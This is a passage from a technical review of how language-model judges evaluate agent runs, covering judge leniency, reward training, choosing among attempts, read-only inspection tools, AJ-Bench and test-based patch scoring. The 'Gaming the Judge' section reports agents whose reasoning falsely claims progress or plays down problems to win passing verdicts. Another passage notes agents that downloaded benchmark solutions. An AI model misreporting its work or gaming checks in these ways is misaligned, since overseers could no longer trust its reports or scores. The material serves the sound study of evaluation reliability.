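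Whether leniency matters depends on what the judge is used for. The researchers used each of the 30 combinations of judge and model to estimate success rates for 24 pairings of an agent with a benchmark. The SPA-Bench judge on Qwen passed 98.2% of the successes but also many failures. Its estimates were off by 17 percentage points on average, yet it ranked the pairings much as humans did, with a correlation of 0.92. The stricter AndroidArena judge on Claude had a precision of 91.1% but missed a third of the successes, and its rank correlation was only 0.69. Across all 30 combinations, F1 and balanced accuracy predicted how well a judge would rank agents, but precision did not.

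### Judges as training rewards

The same researchers trained four copies of UI-TARS-7B, a 7-billion-parameter phone agent, each with rewards from a different source. One copy's rewards came from AndroidWorld's own checker, and the others' came from the simple baseline judge, run on a different model for each copy. The agent tried each task eight times, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of the eight. The researchers then used AndroidWorld's checker to measure the success of all four trained agents.

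| Source of the reward | Accuracy against human labels | Trained agent's best success rate, easy tasks | Best success rate, all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| Judge on GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| Judge on GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Judge on Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

More accurate judges produced better agents. The checker had an advantage because it supplied both the training reward and the final score. The GPT-5.2 and Qwen judges were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 had higher precision (93.7% against 80.2%), and the agent trained with it did slightly better. That may be because rewarding failed runs does more harm than missing successful ones. The evidence is thin, though, because the two agents tied at 25.9% on the full set at the end of training. The reported computing time, about 100 GPU-hours per reward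 source, is also consistent with only one training run for each, so chance could explain the smaller differences. All three judges ran on much larger models than the agent, so the experiment didn't test how well a weaker judge would train a stronger agent.

### Choosing among several attempts

The most impressive result from reading alone comes from a slightly different task, choosing among several attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 five times, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model, chose which attempt to submit. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in April that this raised Opus's success rate from 81.8% to 86.4%.

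*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, July 2026) explains the method in full. The judge sees the task, a criterion and the transcripts of two attempts, and scores each attempt on a 20-level scale. Each attempt's final score is the average of all 20 levels, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, whereas an ordinary judge would keep only the most probable level.

Suppose the model, scoring on a five-point scale, gives attempt A a 60% chance of a 5, 30% of a 4 and 10% of a 3, and gives attempt B 50%, 30% and 20%. A judge that reports only the most likely score gives both a 5. Weighting each score by its probability gives A an average of 4.5 and B 4.3, so A ranks higher.

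The full score for a transcript τ of task T also averages over C criteria and K repeated readings:

R(T, τ) = (1/CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | T, c, τ) φ(v_g)

Here v_g is one of the possible scores, p is the probability the model gives that score, and φ converts the score to a number. The main experiments use eight readings and three criteria: whether the run meets the whole specification, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs show signs of failure.

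The method then rescales R to run from 0 to 1 and turns each pair of scores into a preference:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))

In the example, the rescaled scores are 0.875 and 0.825, which gives A a preference of about 0.51. The attempt with the highest average preference wins. To use fewer comparisons, the method first arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares neighbours, so that each attempt appears first in one prompt and second in another. It then compares every attempt only with the leaders.

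Much of the benefit comes from avoiding ties. On pairs of attempts from Terminal-Bench, a judge giving whole-number scores tied 26.7% of the time. In one pair, the agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. The successful attempt waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The other attempt gave up on that run, ran the original query on a modified copy of the database, and used that output for the comparison. In 100 readings, the whole-number judge preferred the successful attempt 12 times and tied 88. Breaking those ties at random would give about 56 correct choices, whereas the averaged 20-level score gave 77.

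Kwok and colleagues gave the judge no tools and no access to the environment or the benchmark's tests. They define a transcript to include the agent's messages, code edits and tool calls, along with the earlier interaction. They don't say whether the judge saw the agent's private reasoning or how they shortened long outputs. A terminal transcript can be unusually informative because the agent often runs its own tests and the transcript records the results. In the database example, the judge could see how each agent had checked its work, and inferred which query was more likely to be right.

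In the July experiments, which used GPT-5.5 as the agent, the judge's choices raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. Choosing a successful attempt whenever there was one would have given 92.1%, so the judge achieved about 38% of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up set of 500 software bugs, the success rate rose from 76.1% to 78.2%, about 25% of the possible gain. The 76.1% is the average of three different models, the best of which scored 76.8% alone.

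Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so the gains amount to about four tasks in April and three in July. The reference labels also had problems, and a revision that Terminal-Bench (2026) released in May fixes 28 of the tasks. The April runs used an agent program called ForgeCode, and Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* lists several trials in which ForgeCode's agent had downloaded the solution from the internet. It isn't known whether any of the attempts given to Gemini were affected. The July runs used a different program, so their smaller gain is more reliable.

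Choosing the better of two attempts is also easier than deciding whether one attempt succeeded. If all five attempts fail, the method still submits one. Even when one attempt in a pair had succeeded and the other had failed, the method chose correctly only about 78% of the time.

Accuracy on such pairs improved somewhat when GPT-5.5, a stronger reader, analysed each pair and Gemini turned that analysis into scores. It rose from 74.7% with Gemini alone to 80.1% with one reading, and from 77.5% to 81.2% with sixteen. Almost a fifth of the pairs were still judged incorrectly, and these figures don't show whether the evidence was missing or the models read it poorly.

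### The agent's account of its own work

The agent's stated reasoning can help a judge follow a run, but it can also contain false claims. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests how much this reasoning affects the verdict. The researchers had a model rewrite the reasoning at each step of 800 web runs, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. Nine models then judged the original and rewritten versions.

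Some rewrites changed only the tone, while others claimed progress that had not happened. Changing the tone typically raised the false acceptance rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. False claims of progress raised it by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4.1V. Larger judges were not reliably more resistant. With false claims in the transcript, both the GLM judge and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge passed more than half of the failed runs, while o4-mini and GPT-5 mini were more resistant. Judges with similar F1 scores on the original transcripts could react very differently to the rewritten ones.

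These errors differ from those caused by missing evidence. In one case the agent clicked the wrong date and the transcript recorded the click, but the judge still accepted a statement that the date was right. Poor reading of images explains only part of the problem. When the researchers gave GPT-4o written captions instead of screenshots, false claims raised false acceptance by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 points with screenshots.

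The remedies they tried helped only in part:

- **Warning the judge** not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the increase for GPT-4o from 27 points to 18, and for o4-mini from 7.5 to 3.
- **Listing the task's key points first**, as WebJudge does, helped some models and not others.
- **More computation**, through majority votes or longer thinking, reduced the effect but left high rates of false acceptance.
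- **Removing the reasoning** removes the false claims with it, but recall fell for most models, by as much as 13 points for o4-mini.

Judges that became harder to mislead generally also passed fewer real successes. The researchers conclude that the remedies mostly make a judge stricter, without making it better at telling real progress from invented.

The rewrites were deliberate, so the results don't show how often agents mislead judges in ordinary use. In a smaller live test, two agents running on the same model attempted 50 tasks. The researchers told one to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and play problems down. The agents' true success rates were almost the same, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's rate by about 20 and 23 percentage points.

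Leaving the reasoning out seems to matter less on phone tasks than on web tasks. The simple phone judge reached 90.8% with GPT-5 mini without it, and adding it to three screenshots gained at most about 3 points, so a judge of phone tasks can probably do without it. On web tasks, leaving it out may lower recall too much. In that case, a developer could judge each run both with and without the reasoning, and check the environment when the verdicts differ. None of these studies tested this, and it would miss any run where both verdicts are wrong.

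## Letting the judge open files and query databases

Access to the app's data could have settled the earlier case in which no screenshot showed the playing queue. Sun and colleagues describe a similar case in which their judge read the queue from the app's playback database and found it in the requested order, while both comparison judges marked the run as a failure. Such a query works only if the database is still in the state the agent left it in, so the first step is to preserve that state.

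### Preserving the final state

The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the initial state E₀ before the agent starts.
2. When the agent stops, save a snapshot of the final state E₁, or keep the exact actions a₁, …, aₙ so that a program can replay them from E₀.
3. After a replay, confirm that it gives the same result as the original run.
4. Give the judge tools that can read the preserved state but can't change it.
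5. Compute a digest of the stored data before and after judging, and discard the verdict if the two differ.

A digest is a short fingerprint of a large amount of data. For a folder, a program can hash the contents of every file, sort the list of paths and hashes, and hash that list to get the digest. Changing one byte in one file then changes the digest. For a database, hashing the rows in a fixed order is better than hashing its files, because database software can rewrite the files without changing any row.

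Sun and colleagues' software records the phone's application storage before each task. In one run, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three, but both comparison judges passed the run. The phone's media library lists every clip on the device, and the earlier record lets a judge count only the new ones.

A snapshot is the simpler way to preserve E₁. Sun and colleagues snapshot a whole emulated phone and can restore it in about 15 seconds, while one pass by the judge takes about 100 seconds. They take the snapshot after the benchmark's own checker has run, but taking it before is safer because the checker might change something too.

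Snapshots don't help with runs that someone else has already recorded. Shi and colleagues built their benchmark, *AJ-Bench*, mostly from such recordings, so they used replay, in which a program sets up the task's original environment and executes the agent's actions in order. File and database tasks run on a local machine, and each desktop run gets a separate cloud machine.

Replay relies on every action having the same effect the second time. A click at fixed coordinates misses if a pop-up window covers the button, and a file command fails if it names a temporary folder that no longer exists. Shi and colleagues therefore removed desktop tasks with feedback pop-ups and kept only those that reached the same final state when repeated.

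That filter shows that the replays agree with one another. They could still all differ from the original run, for example if the agent downloaded a file that has since changed. A stronger test compares the replay with a digest D of the original final state:

D(replay(E₀, a₁, …, aₙ)) = D(E₁)

If nobody saved D(E₁), the next best option is to run the task's checker on the replayed state and see whether it returns the original verdict. This catches only differences the checker tests for.

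### Giving the judge read-only tools

The operating system can enforce read-only access to ordinary files and databases. The builder can attach the folder in read-only mode and give the judge a database account that can only read rows. Telling the judge in the prompt not to change anything is weaker protection. *AJ-Bench* prompts the judge to check the state in file and database tasks. Its desktop judge can click, type and drag, so it could alter the document it is grading. The separate machines at least keep such damage from spreading to other runs.

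On a phone, the builder has to write the restricted tools. Of the seventeen commands in Sun and colleagues' set-up, eleven read data that persists, such as files, database rows and settings. The other six read things that can change at any moment, such as the current screen. The software labels each result as persistent or changeable. Reading the clipboard disturbs the screen, so that command runs last.

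Finding the right file or table is harder for a judge than reading it. An instruction to save a note doesn't specify which folder or database table the app uses, and a judge that guessed the location would report many saved notes as missing. Sun and colleagues' judge lists the relevant apps, folders and tables before it writes any checks. It also treats a failed file search as weak evidence that the file is missing, because the file may exist under another name.

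Their digest covers only the stored data that the planned checks read, so it would miss a change elsewhere on the phone. Restoring the snapshot before each new inspection removes most of that risk.

### How AJ-Bench compares the judges

Shi and colleagues collected 516 runs on 155 tasks in seven categories. Two of the categories, file tasks and PostgreSQL database tasks, directly test giving the judge access to files and databases.

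| Category | Tasks | Runs | Judge's tools | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 9 | 27 | 22, for browsing the web | Majority vote of six models |
| Deep search | 52 | 156 | The same 22 | Human annotators |
| Files | 24 | 129 | 14, for the replayed folder | Checker, then manual review |
| PostgreSQL | 18 | 100 | 9, for the replayed database | Checker, then manual review |
| PowerPoint | 21 | 42 | 15, for the live desktop and the transcript | Checker, then manual review |
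| Word | 12 | 24 | The same 15 | Checker, then manual review |
| Excel | 19 | 38 | The same 15 | Checker, then manual review |

In the search tasks, the agent only writes an answer, so there is no final state to restore. Wide search asks for many facts of the same kind, and deep search needs several steps of research. The labels apply to individual items in the answer, and the inspecting judge checks each item on the web. In one example, an agent gave 9 August 2025 as the date of the latest version of a technical report. The judge without tools couldn't confirm or refute this, but the judge with a browser opened the report's page and found the date 19 September.

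The file and database runs come from several models, with at most three successes and three failures per task. For the desktop tasks, Shi and colleagues included long successes and short failures so that a judge couldn't do well just by assuming that long runs had failed.

Thirteen models judged from the transcript alone, and two of them, GPT-5 mini at low reasoning effort and DeepSeek-V3.2, also judged with tools. Scores are F1 averaged over three repetitions, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the seven categories. Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge from the transcript alone.

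| Category | Gemini 3 Pro, transcript | GPT-5 mini, transcript | GPT-5 mini, tools | Gain | DeepSeek, transcript | DeepSeek, tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 72.7 | 60.8 | 65.9 | 5.1 | 63.7 | 72.5 | 8.8 |
| Deep search | 81.3 | 68.4 | 75.7 | 7.3 | 62.9 | 82.1 | 19.2 |
| Files | 75.7 | 60.4 | 67.5 | 7.1 | 60.3 | 72.6 | 12.3 |
| PostgreSQL | 73.2 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 1.8 | 66.3 | 72.7 | 6.4 |
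| PowerPoint | 76.1 | 45.1 | 76.3 | 31.2 | 58.4 | 83.1 | 24.8 |
| Word | 72.1 | 48.4 | 72.2 | 23.8 | 69.8 | 78.6 | 8.9 |
| Excel | 74.3 | 64.4 | 81.9 | 17.5 | 70.1 | 79.7 | 9.6 |
| **Overall** | **75.1** | **59.0** | **72.4** | **13.4** | **64.5** | **77.3** | **12.9** |

With tools, both weaker judges improved in every category. DeepSeek overtook Gemini 3 Pro overall, and GPT-5 mini came within three points of it. GPT-5 mini also scored 11 points higher than the full GPT-5 model, which got 61.0 from transcripts.

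On files and databases, though, neither weaker judge matched Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek was 3.1 points behind on files and half a point behind on databases, and GPT-5 mini was 6 to 8 points behind on both. Shi and colleagues' own table doesn't support their claim that their inspecting judges consistently outperform the best transcript readers.

### Why the desktop gains are so large

The desktop results depend heavily on what the transcript judges received. Their prompt has slots for two pieces of text, the instruction and the transcript. The sample transcript in the paper lists mouse clicks with their coordinates and the names of the screenshot files, but nothing in the description suggests that the judges saw the images themselves. If a judge is told only that the agent dragged the mouse from (325, 364) to (700, 364), it can hardly tell what moved.

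GPT-5 mini's errors fit this explanation. On Word tasks, it marked 56% of the successful runs as failures and 39% of the failed runs as successes, which gives a balanced accuracy of 53%, barely better than guessing. With tools, its balanced accuracy was 72%.

The inspecting judge could see earlier states as well as the final one, because one of its tools opened any step of the transcript and showed a text outline of the elements on screen at that point. In one PowerPoint task, the user wanted an image moved to the right side of the second slide. The judge saw the image on the left at the first step, then on the right both at the step after the drag and in the live window. A transcript reader with screenshots could have seen the same movement. The 31-point gain on PowerPoint therefore combines the benefit of access to the live desktop with the benefit of seeing the screen at all.

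The judges' instructions also differed. The transcript judge had to look for any errors, inconsistencies or failures in the execution. The inspecting judge's prompt is several pages long and includes instructions to judge the result, accept other methods that reach it, and disregard mistakes the agent later corrected. Those instructions alone would make a judge fail fewer good runs. On PowerPoint, the whole improvement came from failing fewer good runs. GPT-5 mini passed 15 of the 21 successful runs, up from 7, while its false acceptance rate stayed near 15%. Unlike Mohammadi's experiment, *AJ-Bench* doesn't test input and instructions separately, so it can't show how much of the desktop gain comes from the prompt.

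Under both prompts, the judge must reject any claim it can't verify, which accounts for much of the gain from tools in the search tasks. Without a browser, the judge can check claims only against its memory, so it rejects many true ones. On deep search, DeepSeek rejected 49% of the correct items without tools and 17% with them.

### What file and database access changed

The file and database comparison is cleaner because commands and their results are already text. The transcript also tends to contain more of the evidence, since an agent that writes a file has to include the contents in its command. That may be one reason the gains are smaller. The table gives the error rates behind the F1 scores.

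| | Files: failures passed | Files: successes failed | Files: balanced accuracy | PostgreSQL: failures passed | PostgreSQL: successes failed | PostgreSQL: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, transcript | 42.3% | 34.5% | 61.6% | 45.9% | 26.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, tools | 38.0% | 25.3% | 68.3% | 34.6% | 29.1% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek, transcript | 49.8% | 30.5% | 59.9% | 69.8% | 11.3% | 59.4% |
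| DeepSeek, tools | 49.3% | 8.6% | 71.0% | 56.6% | 6.4% | 68.5% |

The GPT-5 mini judge gained 1.8 points on databases because it passed fewer of the failed runs, though it also rejected slightly more of the successful ones. F1 barely changed, while balanced accuracy rose by 4.2 points.

On file tasks, access to the folder helped DeepSeek recognise good work, but it still passed half of the failed runs, almost exactly as many as without access. On database tasks, it passed more than half of the failed runs even with tools.

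DeepSeek, as the judge, rarely failed to check the files or databases. Shi and colleagues sorted its errors on these tasks by cause, and more than 90% came from misreading what a tool returned or drawing faulty conclusions from correct evidence. A stronger model might avoid these errors with the same tools, unlike errors caused by a database row missing from the transcript.

### Checking a file task step by step

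One of the file tasks shows why reading the right files isn't always enough to judge the result. The user asks the agent to find all the 2024 dates mentioned anywhere in a folder and list them in chronological order in a new file, timeline.txt. Each line must give a file's path and a date it mentions. If a file gives only a month, the agent should use the first day of that month, and if it gives only the year, the agent should leave that mention out. A date that appears twice in one file counts once.

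The agent looked at the folder structure, read the files in a single command, wrote timeline.txt and reported that it had finished. The transcript in the paper shows the commands but not their output. A judge with only this version could read the agent's list in the command that wrote the file and check its format and order, but not whether any of the dates were right, because the original documents aren't included.

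The inspecting judge worked as follows:

1. It listed the folder and found that timeline.txt existed.
2. It opened timeline.txt and read the entries.
3. It opened three of the files named in the list and confirmed that they mention dates in 2024.
4. It compared four entries, the first three and the last, and concluded that the list was in order.
5. Later, it opened four other files to look for dates the agent had missed, and found none.
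6. It passed the run with high confidence.

Opening the source documents was the valuable part. Opening timeline.txt mainly confirmed that the write command had worked.

Some of the checks don't fully support the verdict. Reading four entries doesn't show that the whole list is in order, and finding some dates in a document doesn't show that the agent found all of them. A short program that collected every date from every file and compared the results with timeline.txt would be more reliable, though someone would still have to decide whether a date "clearly indicates" 2024. Shi and colleagues print the example without its reference label, so it illustrates the method but doesn't prove that the verdict was correct.

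### Testing the overall average

The overall score gives each category the same weight, although Word has 24 runs and deep search has 156. The three desktop categories hold a fifth of the runs and supply about three quarters of GPT-5 mini's average gain. Weighting the gains by the number of runs gives these results:

| Average gain in F1 | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Seven categories, equal weight | 13.4 | 12.9 |
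| Seven categories, weighted by runs | 9.5 | 13.7 |
| Files and PostgreSQL only, weighted by runs | 4.8 | 9.7 |

DeepSeek's average goes up because its second-largest gain was on deep search, the biggest category. But its lead over Gemini 3 Pro shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.7, so the claim that it overtook the best transcript reader depends partly on the weighting.

F1 also overrates lenient judges. The published error rates imply that 58 of the 129 file runs, 47 of the 100 database runs and half of the desktop runs succeeded. Including the search items, a judge that accepts everything would average an F1 of about 67. Only four of the thirteen judges that read transcripts beat that. GPT-5 mini scored well below it, at 59.0 from transcripts, mostly because it was strict.

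Tools still help when performance is measured by balanced accuracy, which removes this distortion. Averaged over the seven categories, they raise GPT-5 mini's balanced accuracy from 60.7% to 72.6% and DeepSeek's from 64.6% to 75.1%. Shi and colleagues give error rates for only these two models, so the same comparison cannot be made for Gemini 3 Pro.

They also report 95% confidence intervals. The intervals don't overlap in eight of the fourteen comparisons between a judge with and without tools, but they do overlap for GPT-5 mini on files and databases. The intervals come from three repetitions on the same runs, so they measure how much the judge's answers vary, not how the results might change on new tasks. With 12 successful Word runs, one changed verdict moves recall by more than 8 percentage points.

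### More turns, more reasoning and other models

Shi and colleagues varied the number of turns DeepSeek could take, from 1 to 32, on files and the three desktop categories. More turns raised F1 in all four. The first few turns helped most, though F1 on Word and PowerPoint kept rising with longer inspections. A judge needs several turns just to find the right file or slide, so it gains much less from access when the limit is very low.

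Extra reasoning had less consistent effects. GPT-5 mini's overall F1 was 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. On files, medium effort raised its F1 from 67.5 to 75.8, about level with Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek's overall score was 77.1 with thinking mode on and 77.3 with it off. Thinking mode lowered its score on files by 3.8 points and raised its score on databases by 1.4. Medium effort looks like a sensible first choice for GPT-5 mini, but the differences are small for a benchmark of this size.

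On the desktop, the judge could read the screen as a text outline, a screenshot, or both. Shi and colleagues tested all three options with two models.

| F1 | Text outline | Screenshot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint, GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 69.8 | 77.3 |
| PowerPoint, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.5 | 84.4 | 86.4 |
| Word, GPT-5 mini | 72.2 | 76.9 | 54.5 |
| Word, Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 91.7 | 66.7 |
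| Excel, GPT-5 mini | 81.9 | 82.9 | 92.3 |
| Excel, Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 85.7 | 90.0 |

GPT-5 mini's scores with the text outline match those in the main comparison, so the inspecting judge there evidently worked without images too. Giving the judge both the outline and images produced the best results for Excel and by far the worst for Word. Shi and colleagues suggest that the extra input can distract the judge. The drop on Word appears with both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but it is based on only 24 runs.

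The software that runs the judge also affects its scores. On the search and desktop tasks, Shi and colleagues tried a second version, called ReAct, which makes the model write down its reasoning before each action. DeepSeek still beat its transcript-only scores in all five categories, and reached 95.2 on PowerPoint. GPT-5 mini beat its transcript-only scores in four, but fell almost 10 points below on wide search, to 51.1. It also scored 11 points lower on PowerPoint with ReAct than with the original software.

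Finally, four more models judged three of the categories with and without tools.

| Model | Wide search | Files | PowerPoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.1 → 72.9 | 76.5 → 78.6 | 78.3 → 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 → 69.9 | 69.8 → 62.7 | 75.6 → 78.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.4 → 72.1 | 58.2 → 62.0 | 69.8 → 80.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 64.2 → 72.0 | 59.7 → 63.2 | 40.0 → 80.0 |

On file tasks, three of these models gained 2 to 4 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 7. Including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek, the six models gained about 3.6 points on average. Gemini 3 Flash scored higher from transcripts alone than either of the two main judges did with access to the folder. For file tasks with detailed text transcripts, switching to a model that reads transcripts better may therefore help more than adding tools, unless the transcript lacks the deciding evidence.

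## Letting the judge run tests on code

A judge can open the right file and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. This was DeepSeek's most common error on files and databases in *AJ-Bench*. With code, the judge can avoid some of that reasoning by running the program. An agent that fixes a bug produces a *patch*, a set of edits to a program's source files. A *test* runs the patched program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one.

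A developer can judge a patch in four ways:

- Score the transcript and the patch with a model trained for the purpose, and run nothing.
- Run the project's existing tests, called *regression tests*, to see whether the patch broke something that used to work.
- Write new tests for the behaviour the user asked for.
- Combine these.

### Two patches that pass the same test

Suppose a function calculates how many pages a list of search results needs, at ten results per page. It divides by ten and rounds down, so 25 results get two pages and the last five never appear. Two agents each write a fix. Patch A rounds up instead. Patch B still rounds down, then adds one. Each agent tries its patch on 25 results, sees three pages and reports that the bug is fixed.

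| Test | Original program | Patch A (rounds up) | Patch B (adds one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 results need 3 pages | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 20 results need 2 pages | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 0 results need 1 page | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The first test reproduces the bug but can't distinguish the two patches, and neither could similar tests with 31 or 47 results. The second test shows that Patch B is faulty. If the project already includes this test, the judge only has to run it. The third test is wrong because it expects an empty page, which nobody asked for, and it favours Patch B.

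A strong judge might spot the fault in Patch B just by reading the code. A weaker judge that can run code doesn't have to follow the arithmetic, but it still has to choose 20 as a test value.

### Tests, a trained scorer, or both

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on SWE-bench Verified. Its 32-billion-parameter agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in one attempt. Given 26 attempts per task, the agent solved 64.4% of the tasks at least once. Different judges then chose which of the 26 attempts to submit.

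The first judge runs tests written by another 32-billion-parameter model, which the researchers trained on 2,203 transcripts of Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing tests. This model explores the project, runs code and writes a script of ten tests. The judge keeps the patches that do best on the regression tests, then counts how many of the new tests each remaining patch passes.

The second judge ran nothing. It was a 14-billion-parameter model, smaller than the agent, trained on 5,700 transcripts split equally between successes and failures. It reads the task, the transcript and the patch, and predicts YES or NO. Its score is

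s = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

The last column of the table gives each judge's share of the possible gain over a single attempt.

| How the judge chose | Tasks solved | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| No choice, one attempt | 34.4% | 0% |
| Trained scorer | 42.8% | 28% |
| Regression tests and new tests | 43.7% | 31% |
| Trained scorer and regression tests | 47.4% | 43% |
| Trained scorer, regression tests and new tests | 51.0% | 55% |
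| Perfect choice | 64.4% | 100% |

The combined judge keeps the patches with the highest trained scores, then adds each patch's score to the number of new tests it passes. The trained score is between 0 and 1, so passing one more test outweighs any difference in score, and the score mainly breaks ties. For example, the scorer might give Patch A 0.6 and Patch B 0.8, perhaps because the second agent sounded surer. If all ten tests are like the 25-result one, both patches pass them all and B wins by 10.8 to 10.6. If one of the ten uses 20 results instead, B fails that test and A wins by 10.6 to 9.8.

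Ties were common. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the new tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. Many tests passed even on the original program, so they didn't reproduce the bug. Others failed on the correct solution, mostly because the tests had errors. On a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning they, like the zero-result test above, passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

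The 20% figure partly reflects a strict definition of when a test separates correct patches from wrong ones. Jain and colleagues compare the best result of any wrong patch with the best result of any correct one. If a correct patch and a single wrong patch both pass a test, the test counts as not separating them, even if it catches every other wrong patch. At least one wrong patch is more likely to pass when there are more attempts.

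Writing more tests was still worthwhile. Five more rounds of test writing raised the combined judge's result from 47.6% to 49.3%, and usually cost less than increasing the attempts per task from 16 to 21, which raised it to 48.4%.

The researchers also argue that the trained scorer relies too much on the agent's stated thoughts. A version trained on patches alone reached 37.6%, compared with 42.8% for the full one. But the transcript also contains the output of the agent's own tests, which is real evidence, so that drop doesn't show that the scorer relies on the thoughts. Another version, which apparently had the transcript without the thoughts, reached 41.4%. If so, the thoughts added only 1.4 points.

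Their other evidence is an incorrect patch to SymPy, a mathematics library, that the scorer passed. The scorer's attention weights, which measure how strongly a model draws on each part of its input, were highest for the agent's claims that the fix worked and covered edge cases. That is one example, and high attention to a passage doesn't prove that the passage changed the verdict. *Gaming the Judge* provides better evidence, because its researchers rewrote the agents' reasoning and measured how the verdicts changed.

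These scores date from April 2025. By July 2026, the three agents in Kwok and colleagues' experiments averaged 76.1% on the same benchmark before any judge chose among their attempts. The useful result from *R2E-Gym* is the gain from combining two kinds of evidence, though that gain may be smaller with later agents.

### A trained scorer for stronger agents

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) argue in *SWE-RM* for scoring patches without running anything. Their scorer, also called SWE-RM, has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them at a time. When they trained the same base model as an agent, it solved at most 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-Coder-Max, the strongest agent SWE-RM judged, solved 67.0%, so by this measure SWE-RM is weaker than that agent.

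The table shows the share of tasks solved when each judge chose among 32 attempts. The two DeepSWE judges are improved versions of the two in *R2E-Gym*, and Agentless is an older method that writes tests.

| Judge | Runs tests | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt | No | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless | Yes | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE, tests | Yes | 54.6% | 67.6% |
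| DeepSWE, trained scorer | No | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | No | 62.0% | 74.6% |

With the stronger agent, the older judges barely helped. Choosing among attempts with Agentless or the DeepSWE scorer gave slightly worse results than submitting a single attempt.

SWE-RM's advantage comes partly from its ability to read long transcripts. Versions limited to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) could score only 12.5% of the transcripts, and their choices solved 67.4% of the tasks. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, the scorer could read every transcript, and its choices solved 74.4% of the tasks. The DeepSWE scorer's limit was 76,000 tokens.

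SWE-RM was also trained on about 100,000 transcripts. Scorers trained on fewer than 5,000 sometimes made worse choices when they had more attempts to choose from, because a single wrong patch with an unusually high score can be chosen over a correct one.

The comparison doesn't show that tests are unnecessary. SWE-RM runs no tests while judging, but the researchers used test results to label its training transcripts. They also compared SWE-RM with each of DeepSWE's two judges, but not with the two combined.

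### Accuracy, calibration and training

A scorer that chooses well among an agent's attempts can still give poor training rewards. Shum and colleagues describe two early scorers that raised an agent's success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points when used to choose among its attempts. When they used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, the agent improved steadily with the first scorer, but training with the second became unstable and collapsed. Choosing depends only on which attempt scores highest, while in training every attempt's score affects the model.

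Two other measures revealed the difference. *AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, so chance gives 0.5. The first scorer's AUC was higher by 0.095. *Expected calibration error* measures whether scores can be read as probabilities. The researchers sort the runs into ten groups by score and calculate

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |success rate in group m − average score in group m|

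where nₘ is the number of runs in group m and n is the total. If 100 runs have an average score of 0.9 but only 60 succeeded, that group's gap is 0.3. The first scorer's calibration error was about a third of the second's.

On runs by Qwen3-Coder-Max, SWE-RM has an AUC of 0.768 and a calibration error of 0.047. SWE-Gym, an older scorer, has almost the same AUC, 0.752, but a calibration error of 0.283, and the patches it chose solved only 65.4% of the tasks. AUC mixes runs from different tasks, so a scorer can get a high AUC partly by giving higher scores to runs on easy tasks, which doesn't help it choose between patches for the same task.

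For the main training experiment, the researchers added SWE-RM's score s to a reward based on tests:

- 1 + s if the patch passed the tests
- 0 + s if it failed them
- −0.5 + s if the agent never finished

The agent trained on both SWE-RM's scores and test results reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone. An agent trained on SWE-RM's scores alone improved faster at first but finished with a lower score than the agent trained on both. On four other benchmarks, it scored about the same as the agent trained on test results alone. An agent trained with a badly calibrated scorer reached only 15% on Terminal-Bench, half the score of the agent trained on test results alone.

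### Writing a checker before any run exists

A judge can also write its tests once per task, before any agent has attempted it. Developers can then run those tests on every later attempt without calling a model again. Researchers have also applied this approach to desktop applications. But the judge has no run to look at when it writes the tests, so it has to anticipate the different forms a correct solution might take.

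Zhang and colleagues built Veritas for this purpose. It is a *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The model builds a checker from the task and the initial environment, without a reference solution, official tests, labels or runs. The checker then examines the patched program on SWE-bench, or the final files on Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks.

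Veritas adds three things to an open-source coding agent called OpenCode. The first is a list of the evidence the checker will receive, so that the model doesn't write checks the checker can't carry out. The second is a library of rules for fields such as banking, which isn't used in these coding tasks because it applies only when the checker can read the transcript. The third is nine principles, such as judging the outcome rather than the implementation, and making each check as loose as possible while still catching wrong solutions. A probe then runs the finished checker. If the checker crashes or passes a solution known to be wrong, such as an untouched environment, the model gets one chance to repair it.

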